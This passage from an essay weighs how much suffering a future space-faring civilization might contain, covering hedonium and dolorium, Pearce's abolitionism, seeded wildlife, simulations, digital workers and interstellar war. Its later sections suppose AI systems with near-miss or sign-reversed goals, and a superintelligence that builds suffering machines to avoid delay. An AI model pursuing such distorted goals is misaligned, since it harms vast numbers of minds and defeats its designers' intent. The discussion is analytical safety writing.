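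Pleasure might also be harder to produce because good states are rarer than bad ones. Gwern, commenting on Shulman's post, pointed out that far more arrangements of a body are deadly than healthy, and expected something similar of minds. In physics, a state that very few arrangements can produce has low entropy and takes energy to create and maintain. If pleasure were a low-entropy state and pain a high-entropy one, pleasure would always use more energy. Gwern added that stimulating a nerve easily causes intense pain, while pleasure is hard to induce.

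Shulman agreed that working bodies have lower entropy than damaged ones and that evolution attached pain to damage, but he answered that a designer need not copy this link. He explained the nerves in a similar way, saying that a burn happens at a particular spot on the skin, where a simple sensor can detect it, whereas the good things in an animal's life are harder to identify. Gwern replied that minds with accurate knowledge of the outside world, and wishes about it, can be satisfied only if the world is in the rare state they want. That seems right for such minds, but hedonium does not need to want anything outside itself. Gwern's reply is stronger if happiness requires real achievements or a real understanding of the world.

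If pain and pleasure take different amounts of resources to produce, the effect on suffering's share depends on whether pain takes less or pleasure takes more. With 1 percent hedonium and 0.01 percent dolorium, the share is 12.5 percent if pain takes a tenth of the resources, as in the table. If pleasure instead takes ten times the resources, the share is about 28 percent, because most of the happiness that was diluting the tools' suffering is gone. Total suffering is higher in the first case, however.

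Vinding raises the separate problem that the tools might suffer intensely. Evolution seems to have favoured intense pain because it motivates, and a competitive future could favour it in designed workers for the same reason. If the tools' suffering were ten times as intense as the model assumes, the share of suffering would be 32 percent even with 1 percent hedonium.

### Views on which no pleasure matches the worst pain

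Some philosophers think that hedonium could not be a counterpart to dolorium, however it was engineered. On the Epicurean view that Vinding discusses, pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone, so a completely undisturbed mind already feels as good as a mind can. Vinding finds this kind of view plausible and cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of intense bliss but denies that pleasure is anything more than the absence of something bad. Such reports are hard to weigh because many people would describe their best moments as more than relief.

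If the Epicurean view is right, hedonium would be matter that does not suffer, and it would add nothing to the happiness side of the ratio. The suffering share would then be 100 percent in any future that contains suffering, however much hedonium was made, so total suffering would be the only useful thing to forecast.

A milder view is that pleasure is real but can never be as intense as the worst pain. This doesn't threaten the optimistic argument in the same way, because a limit on intensity wouldn't limit the total. As Knutsson stresses, hedonium would produce the largest amount of pleasure, which could consist of many mild pleasures rather than a few extreme ones. Someone could still hold that no number of mild pleasures makes up for an hour of agony, but that is a moral judgment, and people who disagree about it could make the same forecast.

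Shulman suspects that people would give pain less extra weight relative to pleasure if they had felt both extremes, since nobody today has experienced anything like hedonium. Vinding replies that most people have never experienced the worst suffering either, so their inexperience could bias them in either direction.

### Whether anyone would build hedonium

Shulman's formula doesn't help if the amounts of hedonium and dolorium are both close to zero. A commenter called Hedonic Treader argued that they might be if civilization spread through open competition, because groups that used their resources on bliss would fall behind groups that used them to multiply. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, made a similar point about wireheading, the stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres through electrodes. In HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), he says that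 wireheads would not want to raise baby wireheads, so selection would work against the practice.

Hedonium would not have to reproduce or defend itself, though, if someone else built and protected it. Altruists would then only need to keep a small part of civilization's resources during the competition, perhaps by postponing their aims, as Shulman suggested.

Altruists would also need to want hedonium in particular. In an interview with Raal (2025) in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce says that wireheading repels most people, partly because it seems to make a mockery of human relationships and culture. Hedonium would be even further from anything they recognize as a good life. Altruists who shared this distaste might instead create happy societies, with friends, music and work worth doing. If such a society produced ten units of happiness per unit of resources, spending 1 percent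 on it would lower the share of suffering only to 45 percent. The argument from weak benevolence depends on hedonium's enormous yield, and few people today seem to want hedonium.

Pearce thinks a compromise is possible in which a civilization of very happy people lives surrounded by vast expanses of hedonium. The people would need only a small region, so a classical utilitarian could still get almost everything they hoped for. But Pearce says nobody knows what hedonium would be. Countless separate specks of pleasure would be very different from large unified minds in bliss, and he doubts that digital computers can support unified minds at all. If he is right, builders who filled a star system with computers to produce hedonium might create no happiness.

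*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 experts and other knowledgeable people. Most doubted that digital minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare within ten years. They were split on whether people would create digital minds deliberately or as a by-product of other work. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds especially likely or important. Ten years is also very short compared with the time it would take to settle a galaxy, so the answers are weak evidence about hedonium in the far future.

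Doubt about whether anyone will build hedonium affects the two kinds of average very differently. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a civilization spends 1 percent of its resources on hedonium, and a 90 percent chance that it builds none and has a suffering share of 50 percent. The expected share is 45.5 percent, only slightly below the 50 percent expected with no chance of hedonium. The share of expected totals is much lower, at 25 percent, because the unlikely future with hedonium contains most of the expected happiness. The possibility of hedonium is therefore mostly a reason for optimism about the share of expected totals.

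### Whether hedonium and dolorium would rise together

In the model so far, the amounts of hedonium and dolorium are independent. In the same comment on Shulman's post, Hedonic Treader argued that they are probably linked. A rival can extort resources by threatening to create extreme suffering, but only from a victim who cares about suffering. The powerful groups most likely to build hedonium are those that care about welfare, so their rivals would have the most to gain from threatening to build dolorium. If no powerful group cared about welfare, there would be little reason to make either.

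Suppose that for every ten units of resources spent on hedonium, rivals spend one on dolorium. With 1 percent of resources in hedonium, the suffering share is 12.5 percent, and suffering is about three times as high as it would be without hedonium or dolorium. With 10 percent in hedonium, the share drops to 9.4 percent, but suffering is about 21 times as high. More hedonium can never bring the share below one eleventh, or about 9 percent, because every ten units spent on hedonium lead to one spent on dolorium. Ten to one is the most favourable ratio of altruistic to cruel spending that DiGiovanni was willing to assume.

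If the link is real, the forecast of a lower share of suffering still holds unless dolorium nearly matches hedonium. But the link greatly weakens the claim that weak benevolence is harmless, because a civilization that cared about happiness could then contain far more suffering than one that cared only about growth. Without the link, building hedonium leaves total suffering almost unchanged.

One reply in the comments asked whether threats of extreme torture would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. An indifferent group that wanted something from an altruistic one could offer to build hedonium in return. In that case, concern for welfare would lead others to create happiness as well as to threaten suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such trade to be possible, and they expect blackmail to involve few resources because it leaves everyone worse off. If producing hedonium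 created one unit of suffering for every hundred units of happiness, the share of suffering could not fall below about 1 percent. Total suffering would still rise with every unit of hedonium, so people concerned mainly about suffering would have a reason to worry even about well-meaning plans to spread happiness through space.

### Abolishing suffering instead

Pearce proposes removing the capacity for suffering. He thinks wealth and political reform cannot do this, because people's moods tend to return to a level that is partly inherited. Drugs might raise that level, but he prefers to change the genes behind it.

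Pearce argues that people don't need pain to stay out of danger, because a mind only has to notice that some things feel better than others. On a scale where human feelings now run from −10 to +10, he imagines descendants whose feelings run from +70 to +100. Touching a hot stove might take such a person from +95 down to +70, which would give them a reason to pull their hand away even though they never felt anything unpleasant. As evidence that this could work, he points to the few people who are extremely happy all their lives. He says they still respond appropriately to events and tend to be energetic and productive.

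If every mind worked like this, the share and total amount of suffering would both be zero in a civilization of any size. But if the reform missed 1 percent of the sentient tools in the resource model, and they suffered as much as before, a civilization a trillion times larger than an unreformed one would contain ten billion times as much suffering, even though the suffering share would be only half a percent.

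A minority that controls 1 percent of a civilization's resources can lower the share of suffering without anyone else's cooperation by building hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Abolishing it across the civilization would require altering minds that belong to people who don't care about suffering, so the change would have to suit almost everyone, including those competing hardest for resources.

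For people, Pearce relies mainly on parents' choices. He expects that most parents who can choose their children's typical mood will choose a happy one, if only because happy children are more fun to raise. He admits that this argument is not decisive, since if people stop ageing, for example, society may have to limit births and make such decisions collectively. Even then, he thinks society would be unlikely to choose to create people prone to depression. By 2025 he regarded attachment to the status quo as the biggest obstacle. He told Raal that one could already sketch a hundred-year plan to abolish suffering, but that he doubted society would carry it out.

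Competition could undo the reform even after most people had accepted it. If fear of agony makes workers try harder than the prospect of slightly less bliss does, groups that keep minds capable of agony will have an advantage. The very happy people Pearce describes are encouraging, but they can still feel some pain, so they don't show how well a mind would function without it.

Pearce would also redesign animals, which cannot choose for themselves, and their ecosystems, using contraception and genetic engineering. He does not assume that future people will be kinder than we are. In the HedWeb talk, he says that most shoppers would still choose free-range eggs if battery eggs were a penny cheaper, but that sales fall sharply if free-range eggs cost even 20 pence more. He concludes that the abolition of suffering could extend to all living things if technology made the sacrifice trivial, which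 he calls "a big if". Shulman's argument needs weak benevolence to move only a few people to build something, but Pearce's needs it to change what everyone else does, so it works only where kindness requires almost no sacrifice.

His plan does not account for suffering in machines, because he does not believe that digital computers can have minds. He even mentions that people could hand everything unpleasant over to robots and supercomputers. In the 2025 interview he accepts that being wrong about machines would "profoundly affect the abolitionist project". If he is wrong, the robots doing the unpleasant work might be sentient, and people and animals could be free of suffering while a much larger population of machines suffered.

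## Accidental and instrumental suffering in a larger civilization

Machine workers are one of several ways a spreading civilization could cause suffering that nobody wanted. Settlers might carry wildlife to other planets, scientists might simulate animals in enough detail that the simulated animals feel, and large computer systems might have parts that suffer unnoticed. Any of these could make total suffering enormous, but the share of suffering would rise only if suffering grew proportionally faster than happiness.

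### Wildlife on other planets

Terraforming means changing a planet's atmosphere, chemistry and climate so that life from Earth can survive there. Settlers would start with hardy microbes, then add plants and perhaps eventually animals. Tomasik (2014) cites a review in which Fogg calls a Mars with animals distant but not impossible. The early stages would be useful even without any sentient creatures, since a thicker atmosphere would block cosmic rays, make flight easier and reduce the need for pressure suits.

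Directed panspermia is the deliberate seeding of lifeless planets around other stars with microbes, in the hope that they will evolve. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested in 1973 that aliens might have started life on Earth this way. A ship moving at a thousandth of the speed of light could cover 100,000 light-years in 100 million years, and frozen bacteria could plausibly survive the trip. Some people want humanity to seed other planets. Michael Mautner would maximize the mass of living matter over time, measured in kilogram-years, though he adds that the quality of life matters too. The futurist Anders Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, expects the cost to fall so far that small countries or wealthy individuals could pay for a mission. A few enthusiasts could then seed planets without anyone else's consent.

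O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that a planet where sentient animals evolved would probably be bad overall, because natural selection makes suffering common among animals on Earth and would do the same elsewhere. This is a good reason to expect a lot of suffering on a seeded planet, but a weaker reason to expect more suffering than enjoyment, because a high death rate among the young does not determine which is greater, as Groff and Ng found when they corrected Ng's model.

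Sandberg and the ethicist Asher Soryl studied the question together and agreed that humanity should wait, although one leaned towards valuing life for its own sake and the other towards valuing only how living things feel. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, concludes that seeding could be extremely good or extremely bad, depending on what makes life valuable and how common life already is.

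Seeding more planets like Earth would not change the share of suffering among wild animals. Wildlife raises the share for the whole civilization only if animals fare worse than everyone else and make up a noticeable part of all experience.

The second condition fails if people build digital minds that feel. If every settled star had one living planet, and digital minds used 1 percent of the star's energy, they would use at least two billion times as much energy as the wildlife, because life on Earth uses so little of the Sun's output. If computers also produce at least as much experience per unit of energy as living things do, the wildlife would add less than a billionth to the suffering share, even if all of it suffered constantly.

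Tomasik expects most spacefaring life to be digital, since a civilization able to send microbes to the stars could also send self-replicating machines. The computers those machines built could run simulated wildlife.

Animals took more than three billion years to appear on Earth, while settlers travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million. An expanding civilization would therefore reach the planets it had seeded with life long before anything on them could feel, and could still decide what to do about them. Suffering on these planets is most likely to go unchecked if people launch the seeding probes and then die out, in which case civilization does not expand.

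Settlers might instead reduce wild suffering, and Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve animals on other worlds. Tomasik doubts that people would support them, because environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone and others would not want to spend the energy. Rescue is also technically harder than seeding, because a capsule of microbes only has to land somewhere suitable, whereas rescuers would have to find the animals, work out what hurts them and manage their ecosystem.

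So the spread of wildlife is an argument that total suffering would rise. It matters for the share of suffering only if digital minds turn out not to feel, because wild animals could then again make up most of the population.

### Simulated worlds

People or machines might simulate creatures that can feel for many reasons. Biologists could rerun evolution to see how often intelligence appears. A civilization wondering whether to expect alien neighbours could do the same for thousands of kinds of planet. Psychologists could create detailed copies of human minds, put them in different situations and then delete them. Bostrom calls cases like this "mind crime".

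Others would want simulations for pleasure. Tomasik imagines nature lovers who visit a virtual version of ancient Earth and want its animals to behave exactly like real ones. Sentient creatures might also appear in simulations that aren't meant to depict nature, such as a fly that hits a hot lamp in a simulated living room.

Simulation could also be a planning tool. Many game-playing programs choose a move with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best results. Tomasik suggests that future systems might plan for war with a much better version of this method. If a simulated war were detailed enough to predict how frightened soldiers would react, the simulated soldiers might be conscious.

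Bostrom's figures for the human brain, which imply about a million operations per second for each neuron, allow a rough estimate of the possible scale. If insect neurons need the same, and there are between a hundred million and ten billion insects per person, each with 100,000 neurons, simulating all their nervous systems would take between 10²⁹ and 10³¹ operations per second. A computer powered by a whole star, at 10⁴² operations per second, could simulate 500 million years of insect life at today's population in between half an hour and two days. Even at the slower speed, it could repeat this about 20,000 times in a century. The estimate leaves out the weather, the plants and everything else a realistic simulation would contain, but these would have to require an extraordinary amount of computation to change its rough scale.

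In a civilization of 10¹³ stars, a computer simulating insects with the energy of one star would use a ten-trillionth of the total. If simulated insects can suffer, their suffering would exceed all the suffering in Earth's history many times over, but it would barely raise the civilization's share of suffering.

How quickly simulations multiply as a civilization grows depends on their purpose. Scientists can share results, so suffering in research simulations, like suffering in laboratory experiments, would grow more slowly than the population and make up a shrinking share of all experience.

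Games, by contrast, could affect the share of suffering as well as the total, because every player may want a world of their own. Sotala and Gloor observe that players of today's computer games routinely kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, so characters could vastly outnumber players. If each player's world contained a thousand sentient characters at a time, 99.9 percent of the population would be characters, and the share of suffering would depend almost entirely on how they fared.

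Games would add suffering only if designers created characters that feel, and a character only has to look frightened, just as an actor can play a dying soldier without being hurt. If the easiest way to imitate fear convincingly involves no fear, games could grow indefinitely without adding any suffering. Tomasik worries that the most realistic behaviour might come from lifelike brains, and nobody knows how closely an imitation can match the original before it has to work the same way.

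Scientists may not need feeling creatures either. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), a sceptic, Alice, suggests that mathematics could replace much of the trial and error. If a planner knows what each outcome is worth and how likely each action is to lead to it, the Bellman equations give the best course of action directly. Her opponent, Brian, accepts that approximations can sometimes ignore fine detail, as a weather forecast ignores individual molecules. But he doubts that they could replace detailed simulation for every problem that depends on messy facts about the world.

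### Feeling parts of larger systems

A subroutine is a part of a computer program that performs a particular task, such as sorting a list. Tomasik uses the term more broadly in Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines*, where suffering subroutines are parts of a larger system that might suffer to some degree but are usually too simple to say so.

Sotala and Gloor point out that pain guides behaviour, and that its evolution in animals suggests it may be the simplest way to do so. A powerful artificial intelligence that needed millions of helpers might give them something like pain for the same reason. It would not necessarily be restrained by empathy like ours, since people evolved to care about each other in circumstances that a system without rivals would not share.

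Alice objects that the parts of a single system all serve the same goal and so have no reason to compete as animals do. Brian replies by citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that processes in the brain compete for influence because central planning works badly there. An artificial intelligence studying physics might likewise divide its computing power among research teams and give more to those that made progress. Such teams could be complicated enough that things could go well or badly for them.

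Brian supports this with global workspace theory, one of the leading theories of consciousness. In LIDA, a computer model of the theory, many specialized processes work on incoming information at once. They form coalitions that compete for attention, and the system broadcasts the winner's content to all the other processes, which learn from it and adjust what the system does next. If consciousness is just this kind of broadcasting, then a stock exchange has at least some of what consciousness requires, because it sends each new price to thousands of trading programs. Brian says he doesn't know whether stock exchanges are conscious. Many people would take the comparison as a sign that the theory leaves something out.

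Such parts might have feelings even if nobody notices them. Tomasik uses a thought experiment in which the citizens of China imitate the neurons of a brain by calling each other on the telephone. If the imitation works, the resulting mind might be happy and relaxed, with no way of knowing that every citizen was exhausted. Simulated people in a paradise might likewise be blissful while processes inside them, or in the computers running them, suffered. Tomasik concludes in his Reducing Suffering essay that for someone who cares a lot about such processes, the total amount of computation might predict future suffering better than how kind the civilization is. He has not decided how much he cares about them.

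Suffering in the parts of computer systems may be the clearest case in which a larger civilization means more suffering whatever its values, since even a humane civilization would use computers. But adding computers would not increase the suffering within each one, so this suffering would grow in proportion to everything else. Its effect on the share depends on how much the parts count. Suppose a happy digital person produces one unit of happiness and contains a million parts that do nothing but suffer. If each part suffers a billionth of a unit, the share is about 0.1 percent. If each suffers a millionth of a unit, it is 50 percent. In both cases, the share stays the same however many such people there are.

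It isn't clear what would count as suffering for such a simple process. In one of Tomasik's examples, twenty programs write data to the same part of a disk, each overwriting the last. If we describe each program as preferring that its own data remain, nineteen of the twenty preferences are frustrated. If we describe each as preferring only that some pattern be on the disk, none are. Nothing about the disk determines which description is right, so for very simple processes a suffering share may not exist even in principle. Processes complex enough to have clear preferences would avoid this problem, but there would be fewer of them. Sotala and Gloor note that such suffering would also be rarer if it requires something sophisticated, such as a particular kind of self-model.

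### What digital workers would feel by default

Digital workers could make up most of the minds in an expanding civilization, so their ordinary welfare matters more to the suffering share than any of the sources above. Their welfare depends partly on how people make them.

A larger civilization might copy human brains into software to use as workers. The copies would inherit human feelings, including pains that evolved to keep bodies alive. Bostrom warns that anxious or unhappy copies might be the most productive, and imagines a worker who runs on a steep treadmill for 49 years without a break until he dies. The economist Robin Hanson expects such copies to work most of the time and still be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that Hanson's argument depends on happy workers being the most profitable, and that he gives no reason for optimism if they are not.

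Designed minds need not inherit the kind of pain that evolved in animals. An animal that ignores a wound may die, but a digital worker can restore itself from a backup, and its builder can give it an alarm that it can't ignore without making it suffer. So the evolutionary reasons for expecting intense pain largely disappear, unless pain motivates workers better than every alternative.

Brian, in the Center on Long-Term Risk dialogue, asks whether designers would motivate their research teams with pleasure at each discovery or with temporary relief from constant discomfort. The mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, gives a partial answer. The program tries to maximize

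G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to G whatever the program does, so the best course of action stays the same. A worker that gets −10 for each mistake and 0 otherwise should behave exactly like one that gets 0 for each mistake and +10 otherwise. If feelings followed the sign of the reward, a designer could replace a life of penalties with a life of pleasures and lose no work.

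When a task has an end, a worker that earns a bonus of c at every step has a reason to stall, which is why programmers often impose a small penalty for each step. But the designer can remove that reason by adding a final reward of c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This equals the discounted value of the bonuses the worker gives up by finishing.

Nobody knows whether a negative number in a program feels bad, or feels like anything. Feelings might instead depend on whether a reward is higher or lower than expected. A well-trained worker's good and bad surprises would then roughly cancel, and changing the reward baseline would make no lasting difference. The mathematics shows only that learning from rewards does not by itself require more penalties than rewards.

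Sotala and Gloor suggest that an artificial intelligence that wanted obedient workers might give them negative emotions but not positive ones. According to the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills, friendships and other resources. The artificial intelligence would have little use for workers with resources of their own.

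If this happened, the share of suffering among workers could approach 100 percent. Because this would apply to every worker, it would raise the share for the whole civilization. Few arguments from by-product suffering imply such a large effect on the share. This argument's weak point is that pleasure also prompts quite specific behaviour in animals, such as eating and mating, so a designer could use it to control workers too.

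Sotala and Gloor also cite evidence that bad events affect people more than good ones. On average, people's well-being never fully recovers from widowhood or disability, whereas the lift from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. They contrast this with a study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta, who were more satisfied with their lives than an outsider might expect, though satisfaction with life is not the same as feeling good. This evidence is relevant to copies of human brains, but we can infer very little from it about minds without human ancestors.

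Perhaps most work doesn't require feeling. Sotala and Gloor discuss West's argument that people are lazy rather than evil, so they stop being cruel when something more efficient comes along. Industrial machines reduced the demand for slaves and forced labour, and the machines presumably felt nothing. If future machines are the same, a civilization could use 10³⁰ of them without adding any suffering. Brian replies that feeling evolved on Earth, possibly more than once, so it is probably useful for something. But machines may not need it even so, just as engineers usually build vehicles with wheels although legs evolved several times.

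Studies of existing systems are relevant only to whether machines can feel. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether language models can detect their own internal states. He inserted the pattern of activity for a particular concept into a model, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models correctly identified the concept about a fifth of the time. Lindsey did not conclude that they were conscious, and a system could monitor itself without feeling anything. If digital minds arise as a by-product of other work, as some of Caviola and Saad's experts expect, people may not notice for some time that the systems working for them can suffer.

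### Whether those who suffer could defend themselves

People who can leave a bad job usually have better jobs. The two future societies that Anthis describes differ in whether most sentient beings have that kind of power.

Unpleasant work may go to machines that feel nothing, and cooperation is another reason for optimism. Families, villages and nations have all gained from working together, and digital minds could too, since those intelligent enough to manage a factory might also be able to negotiate.

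However, minds that other agents have created and always controlled would own nothing and have nothing to trade. If they also took few resources to make, they could easily outnumber everyone else.

History suggests that ability is not enough to protect workers. The roughly 12 million Africans shipped across the Atlantic as slaves were as capable as the people who bought them, but the slaveholders had weapons and the backing of the law. A digital worker would have even less power, because its owner could pause, copy or delete it, or edit out its wish to leave. Anthis notes that we don't know how much control digital minds will have over their own experiences. They might, for example, be able to protect themselves with encryption. He also doesn't know whether many small minds or a few large ones will be more useful. This could matter just as much, because a large mind is more likely to be able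 to argue for its own interests.

Growth raises the share of suffering if minds that cannot protect themselves multiply faster than minds that can, as farmed animals did over the past sixty years. Suppose suffering makes up 50 percent of the experience of the first group and 5 percent of the experience of the second. If the first group has a tenth of all experience, the overall share of suffering is 9.5 percent. If it has nine tenths, the share is 45.5 percent.

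Owners could also voluntarily give their workers some power. In 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, though it said it was highly uncertain whether the models have any moral status. Anthropic lost little by doing this, partly because such conversations are rare. An owner whose workers all wanted to leave would lose much more by granting the same permission.

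### When a good goal goes slightly wrong

The near-miss argument is that an artificial intelligence whose goals almost match human values might cause more suffering than one whose goals are completely different. A system whose goals don't involve minds might create few of them, while one with the goal of filling the universe with happy people would create as many as it could. An error in the second system's idea of a good life could therefore affect nearly everyone.

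Sotala and Gloor describe several ways an AI system could end up with goals that cause suffering. A system that learned its values from human history might learn some that people have since abandoned. In Victorian London, for example, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth objected that it might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. A system might also learn that suffering is noble, or that wrongdoers deserve it. In the most extreme case, a small fault reverses the sign of the system's goal. If V is a measure of everything people value, a system that maximizes −V would seek out whatever they consider worst.

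The argument has different consequences for the share and the total, as these invented numbers show.

| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Suffering share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system carries out human values well | 999 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Near miss | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| The system is indifferent to minds | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The near miss has 80 times as much suffering as the indifferent outcome, but its suffering share is lower because the system also creates a great deal of happiness. A reversed goal would be worst on both measures.

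If the chances of success, a near miss and an indifferent outcome are 30, 10 and 60 percent, near misses account for about 92 percent of expected suffering but about 12 percent of the expected share. If better safety research then lowers the chance of the indifferent outcome to 50 percent, with the difference split equally between success and near misses, expected suffering rises by about 45 percent, from 43 units to 63. The expected share falls from 34 percent to 31, while the share of expected totals rises slightly, from 11 percent to 12. Someone worried about total suffering and someone hoping for a mostly happy future could disagree about whether this research had helped.

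The numbers depend on the assumption that indifferent systems cause little suffering, which Tomasik disputes. He argues that even a paperclip maximizer would have reason to do science, which might include experiments on sentient creatures, and would need intelligent robots to run its mines and factories. He thinks some indifferent systems might cause significantly more suffering than a friendly one, and others less. But he suspects that a utopia could contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies full of paperclip factories, because simulating human-like brains involves many fairly intelligent parts. Anthis considers it extremely unclear whether friendly or indifferent systems would cause more suffering.

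The argument also depends on near misses being reasonably common, and nobody has a good estimate of how common they would be. Many small errors would only make a utopia duller. But the designers would not count some serious mistakes as errors. Anthis is especially concerned that a system could follow human values faithfully and therefore give other creatures only as much weight as people do. If built today, such a system might protect every human being while allowing factory farming to continue.

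### Superintelligence as cause and cure

Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, could cause suffering in all of these ways but could also prevent it. If thousands of independent settlements run their own computers, a ban on cruel simulations works only where someone can enforce it. A superintelligence with final authority over all of them could enforce the ban everywhere.

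The authority would not help if its rules were bad. Sotala and Gloor give the example of creators who tell their superintelligence to give each living person a planet or a galaxy, with no limits on what happens there. Some owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty. A superintelligence might also care about suffering and still accept it. Bostrom's estimates imply that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. A system that took this literally and aimed to maximize happiness might build its first spacecraft with subroutines that suffer if a painless design took longer. A year's delay would lose 3 × 10²¹ lives, which would outweigh almost anything the spacecraft could suffer. The resulting civilization would be mostly happy, with a low share of suffering, but the total suffering of the machines that built it could be enormous.

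A single authority also makes the future more uniform. If thousands of groups each decide how to treat their workers, some will be kind and others cruel, and the overall share of suffering will probably fall between the extremes. Under one authority, the share could be close to zero or very high. The expected share might be the same in both cases, but an extremely bad outcome is more likely under one authority.

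Sotala and Gloor expect work on giving artificial intelligence human values to reduce suffering, because hardly anyone wants suffering on this scale. However, they think stopping a system from creating terrible lives is much easier than making it create wonderful ones, since a wonderful future may depend on getting many details right. They therefore propose safety measures in case this work fails, such as giving a system a simpler, less ambitious goal to fall back on if its main goal fails certain tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested never giving a system a complete description of human values. If its goal were reversed, the system could then do less damage, because it would lack the information to work out what people dread most.

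Measures like these are meant to reduce total suffering. A failed system that fell back on a modest goal might create very few minds, so even a high share of suffering among them would add little to the total.

Safeguards for ordinary digital workers could also lower the share of suffering, and a larger civilization might find them easier to develop. Suppose that finding a painless design takes a billion person-years of research. That is more than a month of work per worker in a civilization with ten billion workers, but only about a third of a millisecond each in one with 10²⁰. Once the design exists, anyone can copy it, so even owners who hardly cared about their workers might adopt it.

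This economy of scale disappears if workers who don't suffer are less productive. If preventing suffering lowers output by 5 percent, an owner of 10²⁰ workers loses the same fraction as an owner of ten, and a rival who accepts the suffering will grow faster than either.

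## Conflict, threats and cruelty

An owner who lets workers suffer to keep output high would switch to a painless design if it produced just as much. Someone making a threat has no use for a painless version, because the prospect of suffering makes the victim comply, and worse suffering makes the threat stronger. Conflict and cruelty are therefore the most likely reasons anyone would produce suffering as efficiently as technology allows.

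Suppose a civilization turns 100 units of resources into 99 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. Someone diverts a thousandth of the resources to dolorium, hardware built to produce pain, which yields 1,000 units of suffering per unit of resources. Suffering rises to about 101 units, and its share rises from 1 percent to just over 50 percent. If they used the same resources to run ordinary workers who did nothing but suffer, the share would reach only about 1.1 percent.

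### The argument that settlers would go to war

In 2018 the philosopher Émile Torres argued in the journal *Futures* that colonizing space would probably lead to catastrophic wars, and summarized the case in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). The argument assumes that no aliens compete for the same stars. It has six steps:

1. Settlers on different worlds will evolve, redesign their bodies and minds, and develop their own cultures, until they are separate species with different values.
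2. These species will not understand or trust each other, and distrust makes even peaceful neighbours arm themselves.
3. Only a common authority or a credible fear of retaliation could then keep the peace.
4. Distance rules out a common authority.
5. The number of species and the power of their weapons rule out reliable retaliation.
6. Wars between settled worlds will therefore be extremely hard to avoid.

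The second step relies on the security dilemma, a concept from international relations. One neighbour buys a knife in case the other attacks. The other sees the knife as a threat and buys a gun, and both are in more danger although neither wanted a fight. Torres adds that members of one species might doubt that another is conscious, and so see nothing wrong with hurting it.

The third step comes from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government would fight over resources, out of fear, and to gain a reputation for violence, as John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) explains. Hobbes's remedy was the Leviathan, a ruler strong enough to stop them. Torres doubts that a Leviathan could work between stars. A call for help from a planet 20 light-years away takes 20 years to arrive, and rescuers travelling at a quarter of the speed of light need another 80. Retaliation is also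 unreliable, because a victim with billions of possible enemies may not know which one attacked.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney concentrates on our own solar system in *Dark Skies* (2020), which influenced Torres before it was published. Gottlieb draws six dangers from the book. Expansion could make wars more violent, let people steer asteroids at Earth with technology meant to deflect them, and loosen restraints on dangerous inventions. It could also help totalitarian governments, split humanity into alien species, and produce hazards nobody has thought of yet.

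Marko Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, expects different conflicts at different stages. Colonies that no longer need Earth may fight for independence. Extremists who reject Earth's moral standards may leave to found "reactionary colonies". Later, mature colonies with different cultures and poor communications may see each other as threats. Kovic still considers space "humankind's best bet for long-term survival", but wants governments to agree on rules first. They have made almost no progress towards this in recent decades.

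### Whether they would distrust each other

Danaher notes that Torres sometimes concludes that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war, and sometimes that such a war is likely. Only the second claim is a forecast, and the first gives no expected amount of suffering until somebody estimates how likely the war is.

Settlers would probably grow different from one another, but people who stayed on Earth might too. Forethought's essay on moral convergence describes a scenario in which some people remain human while others upload their minds and modify themselves into a million different forms, all without leaving Earth. Gottlieb likewise expects people to redesign their bodies whether or not they settle space. Expansion would also put distance between groups. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people often adopt their neighbours' morals to keep the peace or to trade. The Mormon Church,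 for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government. A colony 20 light-years away would face much less of that pressure.

Milan Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), a reply to Torres, disputes that different species would be hostile. Ćirković argues that aggression, defence of territory and favouritism towards kin come from natural selection, which minds that design their own successors would leave behind. This would remove one cause of war but not the security dilemma, in which even two unaggressive minds could arm themselves because neither can be sure what the other will do.

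Danaher's objection is harder to answer. People fight over things they both want, or because they fear someone who can reach them. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little reason to fight, and Danaher asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. He thinks a crowded Earth may be more dangerous than distant colonies.

Some scholars think that democracies rarely fight each other, and that trading partners have too much to lose from war. Torres replies that nobody can guarantee colonies will be democratic or will trade. Trade between stars would be limited because few goods would be worth shipping on a journey of decades, but colonies could still exchange scientific results and designs by radio, which would give each some reason to keep the others alive.

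### Governing and attacking across the stars

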